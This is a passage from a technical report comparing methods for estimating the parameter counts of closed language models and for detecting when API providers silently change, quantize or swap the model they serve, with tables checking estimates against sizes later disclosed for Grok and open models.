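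The curve puts all five models between their active and total sizes, so next-word recall also reflects much more than the active parameters. But the estimates fall well short of the total sizes, whereas in Li's test MoEs did slightly better than dense models of the same total size. One possible reason is that MoEs store less per parameter. According to Benjamin and Lawrence, Allen-Zhu's experiments gave 1.4 bits per parameter for MoEs and 2 for dense models. That would explain a 30% shortfall, but not the 60% or more seen in some of these models.

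The lower bound was below the true size for all 16 MoEs. With so few models, a failure rate of up to about 17% would still be consistent with that result. WizardLM-2 8x22B passed only because of the safety factor, which halved the curve's estimate from 302 billion parameters to 151 billion. The model has 176 billion, so the curve's estimate contradicts Nikolić's argument that an MoE can't appear larger than its total parameter count.

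The lower bound ranged from 86% of the total parameter count for WizardLM-2 to 11% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters and a bound of 111 billion. The comparison with dense models also can't give a bound above 405 billion, because that is the size of the largest dense model in the set.

Nikolić then applied the method to 21 closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. The highest lower bound was 433 billion parameters, for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both had bounds of 405 billion. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both had a bound of 111 billion, which Nikolić reads as a sign that OpenAI had stopped making its models larger. Equal lower bounds can't show that, because a model can be much larger than its bound. MiMo-V2-Pro also has a bound of 111 billion, but it has nine times that many parameters.

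### Where the two methods agree

Both methods assume that closed and open developers train on broadly similar public text, with similar coverage of rare facts for Li's method and similar exposure to famous texts for Nikolić's. As a check, Nikolić ranked the 37 texts by how accurately each model predicted them. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the four obscure texts. But some texts are easier to predict than others, so two models' rankings could match even if one model had seen all of the texts far more often.

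The storage argument also gives Nikolić's method less support than Li's. Suppose the 37 texts contain five million words and each word takes 15 bits to store. At 2 bits per parameter, they would fit in about 38 million parameters, less than 0.5% of the smallest calibration model. Small models have room for these texts but use too little of it to store them. The link between size and recall of famous texts is therefore an observed pattern that a developer's training choices could change.

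Nikolić's test requires turning reasoning off, because hidden reasoning could improve a model's guesses. That rules out GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Li's test can include them, but its estimates shift when reasoning is on.

The table compares the two sets of results. Li's size estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash come from putting the models' published scores into the fitted line.

| Model | Li's estimate, with 90% interval | Nikolić's lower bound | Nikolić's size from the curve |
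|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion (0.5 to 5.1) | 433 billion | 866 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 billion (240 to 2,500) | 405 billion | 563 billion |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 242 billion (76 to 770) | 104 billion | 144 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 billion (15 to 157) | 405 billion | 572 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion (0.33 to 3.4) | 111 billion | 163 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion (0.68 to 6.9) | 111 billion | 122 billion |

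For the first three models, the results are compatible. Nikolić's bounds are below Li's estimates, and the sizes from the curve fall within Li's intervals. The estimate of 1.6 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6 also fits its speed on Google's cloud. It is 8 to 14 times the 117 to 194 billion active parameters inferred from that speed, which is a plausible ratio for an MoE.

The two estimates for Sonnet 4 contradict each other, because Nikolić's lower bound is more than twice the top of Li's interval. Refusals explain the gap well, since Sonnet 4 declined most of Li's harder questions but completed famous sentences about as well as Sonnet 4.6 did.

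The gap between the two estimates is harder to explain for OpenAI's models. Li's estimate for GPT-4.1 is 18 times the size from Nikolić's curve, and one method puts the model above Opus 4.6 while the other puts it below. GPT-4.1's tendency to guess accounts for only part of the gap, since even a two-point penalty leaves Li's estimate at 1.3 trillion parameters. OpenAI might also have trained its models in a way that weakens word-for-word recall, which Nikolić acknowledges would make a model look smaller, but neither paper tests this.

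## Telling which model is served and when it changes

Every estimate of a model's size assumes that the same model answers each time. But a developer can update a closed model without renaming it, and a company that hosts an open model can run a quantized copy without saying so. Token counts can link a model to a family but can't distinguish models within it. Output probabilities distinguish models much more precisely. Comparing plain text works on more APIs but misses more changes.

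### A model's image

Finlayson and colleagues call the subspace containing all of a model's logit vectors the model's image. The image depends only on the output matrix, so two models of the same width almost certainly have different images if their output matrices differ.

To test whether a model produced a given output, an auditor collects as many independent outputs from the model as it has hidden dimensions, then finds the weighted sum of them that is closest to the new output. If the difference is almost zero, the new output lies in the model's image. The auditor doesn't need to know the prompt. Finlayson's team took an output from a version of Pythia-70M saved after 120,000 training steps and compared it with the images of several Pythia models. The output lay only in the image of the version that had produced it, not in those of the versions saved just before and after.

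In the earlier toy model, the third logit is always the first plus the second, and the fourth is twice the first minus the second. Suppose a new hidden prompt changes the hidden vector for prompt A from (1, 2) to (3, 1). The logits change from (1, 2, 3, 0) to (3, 1, 4, 5), but both rules still hold. If the developer instead retrains the output matrix and its last row changes from (2, −1) to (2, −0.9), prompt A's logits become (1, 2, 3, 0.2). The second rule no longer holds, because it requires the fourth logit to be 0.

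Finlayson's team used this difference to interpret changes in an API.

| What the auditor sees | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same image | No update |
| New logits, same image | New hidden prompt or partial fine-tuning |
| New image that differs from the old one by a low-rank change | Fine-tuning with LoRA |
| New image | Full fine-tuning |

The second row also covers retraining every layer except the output matrix, because the image would stay the same.

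LoRA is a fine-tuning method that takes little compute and adds a low-rank matrix to a weight matrix. Applying it at rank 16 to the output matrix of a model of width 4,096 leaves at least 4,080 dimensions of the image unchanged. Outputs from before and after the update would together span at most 4,112 dimensions, compared with 8,192 for two unrelated images. Finlayson's team proposed looking for such updates but did not build a test. LoRA applied only to other layers would not change the image.

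A match is strong evidence, because two models' images would coincide only if someone designed them to. A company that resells an open model in breach of its license can fine-tune it slightly to change its image, so a mismatch is weaker evidence. OpenAI's limit of 20 logprobs per position rules out the test.

### Signatures that are hard to forge

Anyone who has collected a model's image can make up logprobs that lie in it and claim that the model produced them. In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues proposed a signature that is harder to fake. The model's output matrix stretches the sphere of hidden vectors into an ellipsoid, which serves as the signature. To check logprobs, a verifier reverses the stretching and tests whether the resulting vector lies on the original sphere.

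The researchers tested this on four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss. They first adjusted each model's outputs to fit the other models' images, which is how a forger would defeat the simpler test. The distance to the ellipsoid was still smallest for the true source, by several orders of magnitude.

The researchers know of no way to forge the signature without first fitting the ellipsoid. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting enough outputs to do that would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. They call the signature "forgery-resistant" rather than unforgeable because they can't rule out a shortcut.

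The API has to return logprobs for at least as many tokens as the model has hidden dimensions, and the verifier needs the parameters of the final layers, so a customer can't check a closed model alone. The researchers imagine a law that requires developers to share the ellipsoid with a trusted third party, who could settle disputes about whether a model wrote a harmful answer. A forger could still save genuine outputs and string them together so that their top tokens form a text the model never wrote. The third party might catch this by checking whether each output fits the text before it, since logprobs contain a lot of information about the prompt.

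The order in which a model ranks tokens can identify the model, even without the tokens' probabilities, according to *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026). In the toy model, the first logit is always the average of the second and fourth, so the first token can never rank above both of those tokens or below both. This leaves only 8 of the 24 orders. With a realistic vocabulary, a model can produce such a tiny share of all orders that a second model is extremely unlikely to be able to produce an order that the first one produced.

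This signature is sensitive to very small weight changes. The researchers trained Pythia-70M for one more step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. The updated model could not produce any of the 100 full rankings they had collected beforehand.

They also proved that finding an output matrix that fits a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general problem. This doesn't guarantee that every real model is hard to forge, because NP-hardness is about the hardest cases. But when they tried to fit a small 128 by 64 matrix, they generally failed with more than 50 rankings.

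A verifier can use token rankings to check whether leaked weights are genuine. If the API returns an order that the leaked output matrix can't produce, the weights don't belong to the model behind the API. The check needs a long list of tokens, and no signature of this kind works with a list of 20. In one test, telling Olmo 3 8B from its chat-tuned version required the 2,481 most probable tokens.

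### Comparing samples of text

Most customers of closed models see only text. In *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), the customer sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted reference, such as a copy of the open weights, and uses a two-sample test to check whether both sets of answers could come from the same distribution.

Their test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two answers from the reference agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the API also agree at 12, and one answer from each agrees at only 9. The test statistic is

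12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6

The value would be close to zero if the distributions were the same. To judge whether 6 is large, the customer can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see how often a shuffle gives a value that high.

With 25 prompts, 10 samples per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected a median of 77.4% of the models that Gao's team had quantized or watermarked. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. The test detected fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples.

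In the summer of 2024, they applied the test to 31 endpoints at which nine companies served four Llama models. They set the false-alarm rate to 1% and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. If every endpoint had matched Meta's weights, they would have expected fewer than one false alarm. They flagged 11 endpoints, including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this and says that Together did not see the work before publication.

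An endpoint can be flagged even if it isn't running a cheaper model, because a different hidden prompt, a watermark or a bug in the sampling software would also change its answers. Perplexity's answers were less varied than those from Meta's weights, possibly because of its sampling settings.

Outsiders have no reference weights for a closed model, but a customer can save its answers today and use them as the reference later. This makes the test a cheap way to detect unannounced updates. It can show that something changed, but not whether the developer changed the weights, the precision or the hidden prompt.

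### What text-based tests miss

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several text-based methods against a provider trying to save money. They trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of four open models to distinguish the original from an 8-bit copy. The classifiers were right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than chance. Other researchers had earlier used the same kind of classifier to tell unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models from the same series with about 80%.

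Gao's test did little better on the smaller models in this study. It usually detected 8-bit weights about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate, and never more than 20%. Gao's team had found the test good at detecting every alteration except 16-bit weights. Both teams used 25 Wikipedia prompts and 50-token answers, so it's unclear how well the test detects 8-bit quantization in general.

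Cai's team used the larger models, on which the test worked better, to simulate a provider that sends only some requests to the quantized copy. When 20% of requests went to the copy, the detection rate fell to roughly the false-alarm rate. A provider could also recognize well-known benchmark questions and send those to the genuine model.

Exact comparison of outputs, by contrast, raises false alarms. Cai's team sent 100 prompts to several hosts of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, always choosing the most probable token, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies. Comparing logprobs with those from a local copy works better and can detect quantization, but it requires the weights and an API that returns logprobs.

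A cooperative provider could offer stronger proof by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the chip that can certify what software and weights it runs. Cai's team found that this reduced total output by about 3% at 64 simultaneous requests. Customers would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool by Pasquini and others, sends a model a set of chosen prompts and uses the replies to identify it among known models. Li cites an accuracy of over 95% across 42 versions. At 95% accuracy, an auditor who checked 1,000 honest endpoints would misidentify about 50, so one mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that an endpoint is dishonest. The results of Cai's team suggest that LLMmap would give a quantized copy the same label as the original. A hidden prompt that changes the model's style could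 also interfere with identification.

### Shared mistakes and the GPT-5 releases

Li tests whether two models share an ancestor by comparing their wrong answers. Unrelated models may both give the correct founding year for a town, but if both are wrong, they are unlikely to give the same year. Li takes the 400 questions in tiers 5 and 6 of the knowledge test, keeps those that both models answered incorrectly without declining, and calculates the share where their answers match.

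For models from different developers, the median share is zero. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which Li treats as the same weights, have a share of 56%. Li reads 30% or more as a sign of shared weights, 10% to 30% as a common ancestor, and less than 10% as separate training, provided there are at least ten shared errors. Li chose these thresholds by looking at the data and reports no error rate.

| Pair | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Li's reading |
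|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 9 | 89% | Common ancestor |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro | 69 | 10% | Common ancestor |
| Four successive pairs from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 | 11 to 48 | Under 10% | Retrained |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 15 | 0% | Retrained |
| GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 21 | 38% | Unexplained |

Two of the readings have outside support. Anthropic described Opus 4.1 as an update to Opus 4's later training, and the new tokenizer in Opus 4.7 also suggests that model was trained from scratch.

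The GPT-5 releases have few shared errors, meaning questions that both models in a pair get wrong. If two releases shared an ancestor and gave the same wrong answer to such questions 15% of the time, 11 shared errors would leave a 49% chance of at most one match, which Li would read as retraining. With 48 shared errors, the chance of falling below the threshold would still be 13%. Chance is less likely to explain the results for all four pairs together, although the pairs overlap in models and questions and so aren't independent.

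A low share is also hard to interpret. Li acknowledges that the test can't distinguish a model trained from scratch from one whose base the developer has substantially changed. Extensive later training might also change how a model guesses without replacing what it learned first. GPT-5.4 and its Pro version score 10%, which is far too low if they share weights, as GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro seem to. The GPT-5 releases probably differ by more than light fine-tuning, but OpenAI has not confirmed that it retrained them, and this test can't establish that it did.

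High scores can also be misleading. GPT-5 and Grok 4 come from different developers, yet their score is above the threshold for shared weights. Li compared about 14,000 such pairs, so a few high scores could be chance. Models can also learn the same mistakes by training on text that another model wrote, as Li suspects happened with Baidu's ERNIE 4.5. Errors in the answer key can create false matches too. Wikidata dated Makran Medical College to 2015 and Wikipedia to 2017, so two unrelated models that both answered 2017 would have appeared to share a mistake until Li corrected the key. The test also fails when a cautious model declines to answer, because there are no wrong answers to compare.

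### Cursor's Composer 2

Sometimes a stray label identifies a model before anyone runs a statistical test. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes AI coding software, released its Composer 2 model without naming the base model in the announcement. A user examining the software's API traffic found an internal model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and trained it further.

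The name identified the base model, and "rl" probably referred to reinforcement learning, the kind of training Cursor had added. The name alone would have been weak evidence, because a company can call a model anything, but Cursor confirmed the connection. Gao's test would probably have correctly classified Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 as different models, but missed that they were related. Comparing token counts or shared mistakes would have been a better way to detect the relationship, since further training usually keeps the tokenizer and may preserve many of the base model's mistakes.

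## Checking estimates against sizes that became known

Nobody can test an estimate of a closed model's size until the real size is known, which has rarely happened. OpenAI confirmed the hidden dimensions that Carlini's team measured in 2024, but no developer is known to have checked an outside estimate of a parameter count. Elon Musk has publicly stated the sizes of two closed models from his AI company, xAI, and these allow the closest thing to a test.

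### Grok 3 and Grok 4

At an investment conference in November 2025, Musk said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were "based on a 3 trillion parameter model" and that the coming Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. The table compares Musk's statement with outside estimates.

| Source | Grok 3 | Grok 4 | Before or after Musk's statement |
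|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 3 trillion | 3 trillion | |
| Thompson (2026), recalling his 2025 figures | 3 trillion | 3 trillion | Before |
| Li, first version | 2.1 trillion (0.7 to 6.3) | 3.2 trillion (1.1 to 9.4) | After |
| Li, revision | 2.1 trillion (0.6 to 6.6) | 2.0 trillion (0.6 to 6.3) | After |

Thompson, who maintains a table of more than 800 models, dates his estimates to February and July 2025. They match Musk's numbers exactly, but he made little use of the API. He reasoned from benchmark scores, from the more than 100,000 H100 chips in xAI's training cluster, and from xAI's statements that Grok 4 was the result of further training rather than a new pretraining run. He also has private contacts at several laboratories, and what they tell him sometimes determines an entry. He chose the two Grok models as examples himself, and he doesn't list the estimates he got wrong.

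Li's revised estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 are about a third below the 3 trillion parameters Musk gave, and both intervals contain that figure. This is a weak test, since both intervals contain every size from about 640 billion to 6.3 trillion. Li published five months after Musk gave the figure, but fitted the line only to open models, so knowing it could have influenced only the choice of scoring rule. Better evidence is that the two models scored almost the same in the revision, 76.8% and 76.6%, as two models with the same base should. Li had first estimated Grok 4 at one and a half times the size of Grok 3.

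Musk's figure is a round number given in conversation, and a model "based on" 3 trillion parameters may not be exactly what xAI serves. The weights would show the actual size. When xAI released Grok 2's weights, Musk said Grok 3's would follow in about six months, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*.

### Grok 1 and Grok 2

xAI published the weights of Grok 1 in March 2024. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, quotes xAI's description of it as a mixture of experts with 314 billion parameters, of which 25% are active for any token, or about 79 billion.

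The size of Grok 2's download gives a rough estimate of its parameter count. Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source* reports that the download has 42 files totaling about 500 GB and that the model requires eight GPUs with at least 40 GB of memory each. At 16 bits per weight, 500 GB holds 250 billion parameters, and at 8 bits it holds 500 billion. The eight GPUs have at least 320 GB between them, too little for the files as they are but enough for 250 billion parameters stored at 8 bits. So 250 billion is the more likely size, although 500 billion parameters would also fit at 4 bits.

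Neither release tested a method, because nobody outside the companies seems to have estimated either model's size beforehand. Both models could still be used to test methods in future. xAI built Grok 2 to sell as a closed model, so it may resemble today's closed models more than most open ones do. Anyone could run Li's test on it and check whether its score fits the line.

### Large open models

Open models provide many more known sizes. Li's full results include 28 scores for open models with at least 300 billion parameters, counting runs with and without reasoning separately. The fitted line puts 19 of them within a factor of two of the true size. Six fall outside the 90% interval (about three would be expected), and the line underestimates all six. The largest error is for a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters but is estimated at 8 billion.

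This record is worse than the typical error of 1.48 times because Li left out some models before fitting the line. Those models refused unusually often or had lost knowledge in later training. Leaving them out is reasonable for a calibration curve, but nobody can exclude a closed model on these grounds without knowing its true size.

The estimates can rank models in the wrong order, as they did with DeepSeek's V4 models. V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but was estimated at 1.5 trillion. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion but was estimated at 181 billion without reasoning, so the smaller model's estimate was about eight times the larger one's.

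Some of the errors Li singles out are less serious than they appear. The paper's text puts Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters, but its score in the full results corresponds to 86 billion. The larger number is probably left over from an earlier analysis.

Li leaves the size of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro blank, but Nikolić lists it at a trillion parameters. The model's score of 63.5% implies about 300 billion, with an interval that ends at 950 billion, just short of the listed size.

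The test estimated gpt-oss-120b at 106 billion parameters and gpt-oss-20b at 16 billion, both within about 25% of their true sizes. These two open-weight models are the only OpenAI models in the set with a published size, and they are far smaller than the company's flagships.

### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Comparing estimates with the widely repeated figures for these models can show whether two methods agree, but not which method is right.

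The usual figure for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion parameters, which Erdil assumed and Li also lists. GPT-4 scored 68.6% on Li's test, which corresponds to 620 billion. If 1.8 trillion is correct, the recall estimate is about a third of the true size, and the true size is only just inside the estimate's interval.

For GPT-4o, the estimates of total parameters are further apart.

| Estimate | Main evidence | Total parameters |
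|---|---|---|
| Erdil, 2024 | Speed and price | 200 billion (100 to 400) |
| Thompson | Several kinds of evidence | 200 billion |
| Li, first version | Factual recall | 720 billion (240 to 2,100) |
| Li, revised score of 65.4% | Factual recall | 390 billion (120 to 1,250) |

People also attribute a figure of 600 billion to Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. If the figure is correct, Erdil's estimate is a third of the actual size and Li's revised estimate is about two-thirds of it.

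Even then, Erdil could be right that GPT-4o takes about an eighth as much computation per token as GPT-4. According to the same rumors, GPT-4 has about 280 billion active parameters, so an eighth would be 35 billion. A model with 35 billion active parameters and 600 billion in total would have a ratio of total to active parameters of 17, close to the 19 of GLM-5. Erdil's only mistake would then be assuming that GPT-4o kept GPT-4's ratio of about 6.

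### Two incompatible pictures of GPT-5

Li's test estimates that GPT-5 has 2.0 trillion total parameters, with an interval from 614 billion to 6.3 trillion. Someone in an online discussion guessed that it has 4 to 40 billion active parameters.

That guess rests on the assumption that OpenAI would not give away an open model that offered better performance for its cost than the models it sells. On benchmarks, GPT-5 nano falls between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-5 mini falls just above gpt-oss-120b. The two open models have 3.6 and 5.1 billion active parameters, so nano and mini should be about as small. The guess is extended to the full model using price, since each step up the GPT-5 range costs five times as much. Its author called the result super speculative, and in another source's benchmarks nano scores below gpt-oss-20b.

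One way to compare the two approaches is by the ratio of total to active parameters. Among the open models for which Thompson lists both counts, this ratio is 6 for gpt-oss-20b, 23 for gpt-oss-120b, 31 for Kimi K2.6 and 33 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Model | Guessed active parameters | Total implied by recall, with reasoning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.5 to 3 billion | 26 billion | 9 to 51 |
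| GPT-5 mini | 3 to 6 billion | 104 billion | 17 to 35 |
| GPT-5 | 4 to 40 billion | 2.0 trillion | 50 to 500 |

The two approaches give compatible estimates for nano and mini, though the estimated totals may be too low because these models often decline to answer. For the full GPT-5, the estimates imply a ratio of total to active parameters far above that of any of the open models. At least one estimate is probably wrong, and the low end of the active range looks the least believable. At a ratio of 33, even Li's lower limit of 614 billion total parameters would require about 19 billion active ones. With 40 billion active parameters, the same ratio gives a total of 1.3 trillion, which is inside Li's interval.

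Prices give an inconclusive estimate. The same author scaled down GPT-4's rumored 280 billion active parameters by the fall in price from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-5 launched at a twenty-fourth of GPT-4's input price and a sixth of its output price, which gives about 12 or 47 billion active parameters. One participant replied that only the input price depends on active parameters, because generating output requires the chips to read most of the weights regardless of how many each token uses. If so, the estimate would be 12 billion, which would conflict even more with the recall estimate.

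### How accurate each method has proved

| Method | What it infers | Demonstrated error | What would mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of logprobs, with logit bias | Hidden dimension | Exact on five OpenAI models; within one on five of six open models | Unused or fake dimensions |
| Rank of logprobs, without logit bias | Hidden dimension | 23% on average over 32 open models | Too few samples of rare tokens |
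| Token counts | Tokenizer, often the developer | Right in three cases that developers later confirmed; error rate unknown | A borrowed tokenizer, or a reseller's own counting formula |
| Generation speed | Active parameters | Untested on a closed model of known size | Different chips, speculative decoding, faster paid tiers |
| Price | Active parameters | Fivefold change overnight for the same model; one estimate of 145,000 trillion | Markup, discounts, "pro" versions |
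| Factual recall | Total parameters | Typically 1.5 times on open models, but up to 80 times too low; about 1.5 times too low for Grok 3 and 4 | Refusals, reasoning settings, unusual training text |
| Recall of famous texts | Lower bound on total parameters | Held for all 16 open MoEs, but one bound was 11% of the true size | Training that weakens word-for-word recall |
| Cache timing | Whether the server reuses prompts | Agreed with published policies at OpenAI and Anthropic; missed DeepSeek's cache | A cache that saves little time |
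| Varying answers at temperature zero | Dense model or MoE | No threshold separated four open models | Changing batch sizes, kernels or caches |
| Comparison of text samples | Whether two endpoints serve the same model | Detected 77% of altered models in one study, but rarely detected 8-bit weights in another | Hidden prompts, sampling bugs, mixed traffic |

Factual recall has the best-documented record of the methods for estimating size, because Li published results for dozens of models of known size. The errors given for speed-based estimates are mostly calculated from what could go wrong rather than measured on models of known size.

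### Problems that affect every method

A model name doesn't always refer to one set of weights. Musk called xAI's release Grok 2.5, but the name in its files is Grok 2. In ChatGPT, a router sends each question for GPT-5 to one of several models, although API customers choose the model. Suppose a provider secretly split its requests evenly between a model with 100 billion parameters and one with 2 trillion. Their expected scores on Li's test are 56.0% and 76.7%, so the mixture would score 66.3%, which corresponds to a single model with about 450 billion parameters.

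Silent updates cause a similar problem over time. Erdil measured the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so an estimate from another version may describe a different model. Combining a speed from one month with a recall score from another can produce a ratio of total to active parameters that no version had. Requesting a dated version reduces this risk.

Calibrated estimates also assume that closed models resemble the open ones in the calibration set. Thompson suggests that closed models with denser training data may store more facts per parameter than open ones, which would make recall estimates too high. The Grok results suggest the opposite, but they come from a single base model.

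Grok 3 is also one of the few models that can be used to check the extrapolation above a trillion parameters. Li's line predicts a score of 79.5% for a model with 3 trillion parameters, but Grok 3 scored 76.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with about half as many parameters, scored 77.3% when using reasoning. Scores may rise more slowly with size above a trillion parameters, in which case high-scoring models would be even larger than Li estimates. It is just as possible that Grok 3 contains less knowledge than a model of its size could.

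Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. Thompson estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had about 5 trillion parameters and counted the 5.3 trillion in Li's first version as a match. That match depended on a scoring rule that Li later dropped, and Li's revision lowered the estimate to 1.6 trillion.

Developers can also distort the signals on purpose, for example by training a model on the answers to Li's questions to make it look larger. Li describes the full set of questions as public but also says it should remain private, and the questions are already in the public code repository.
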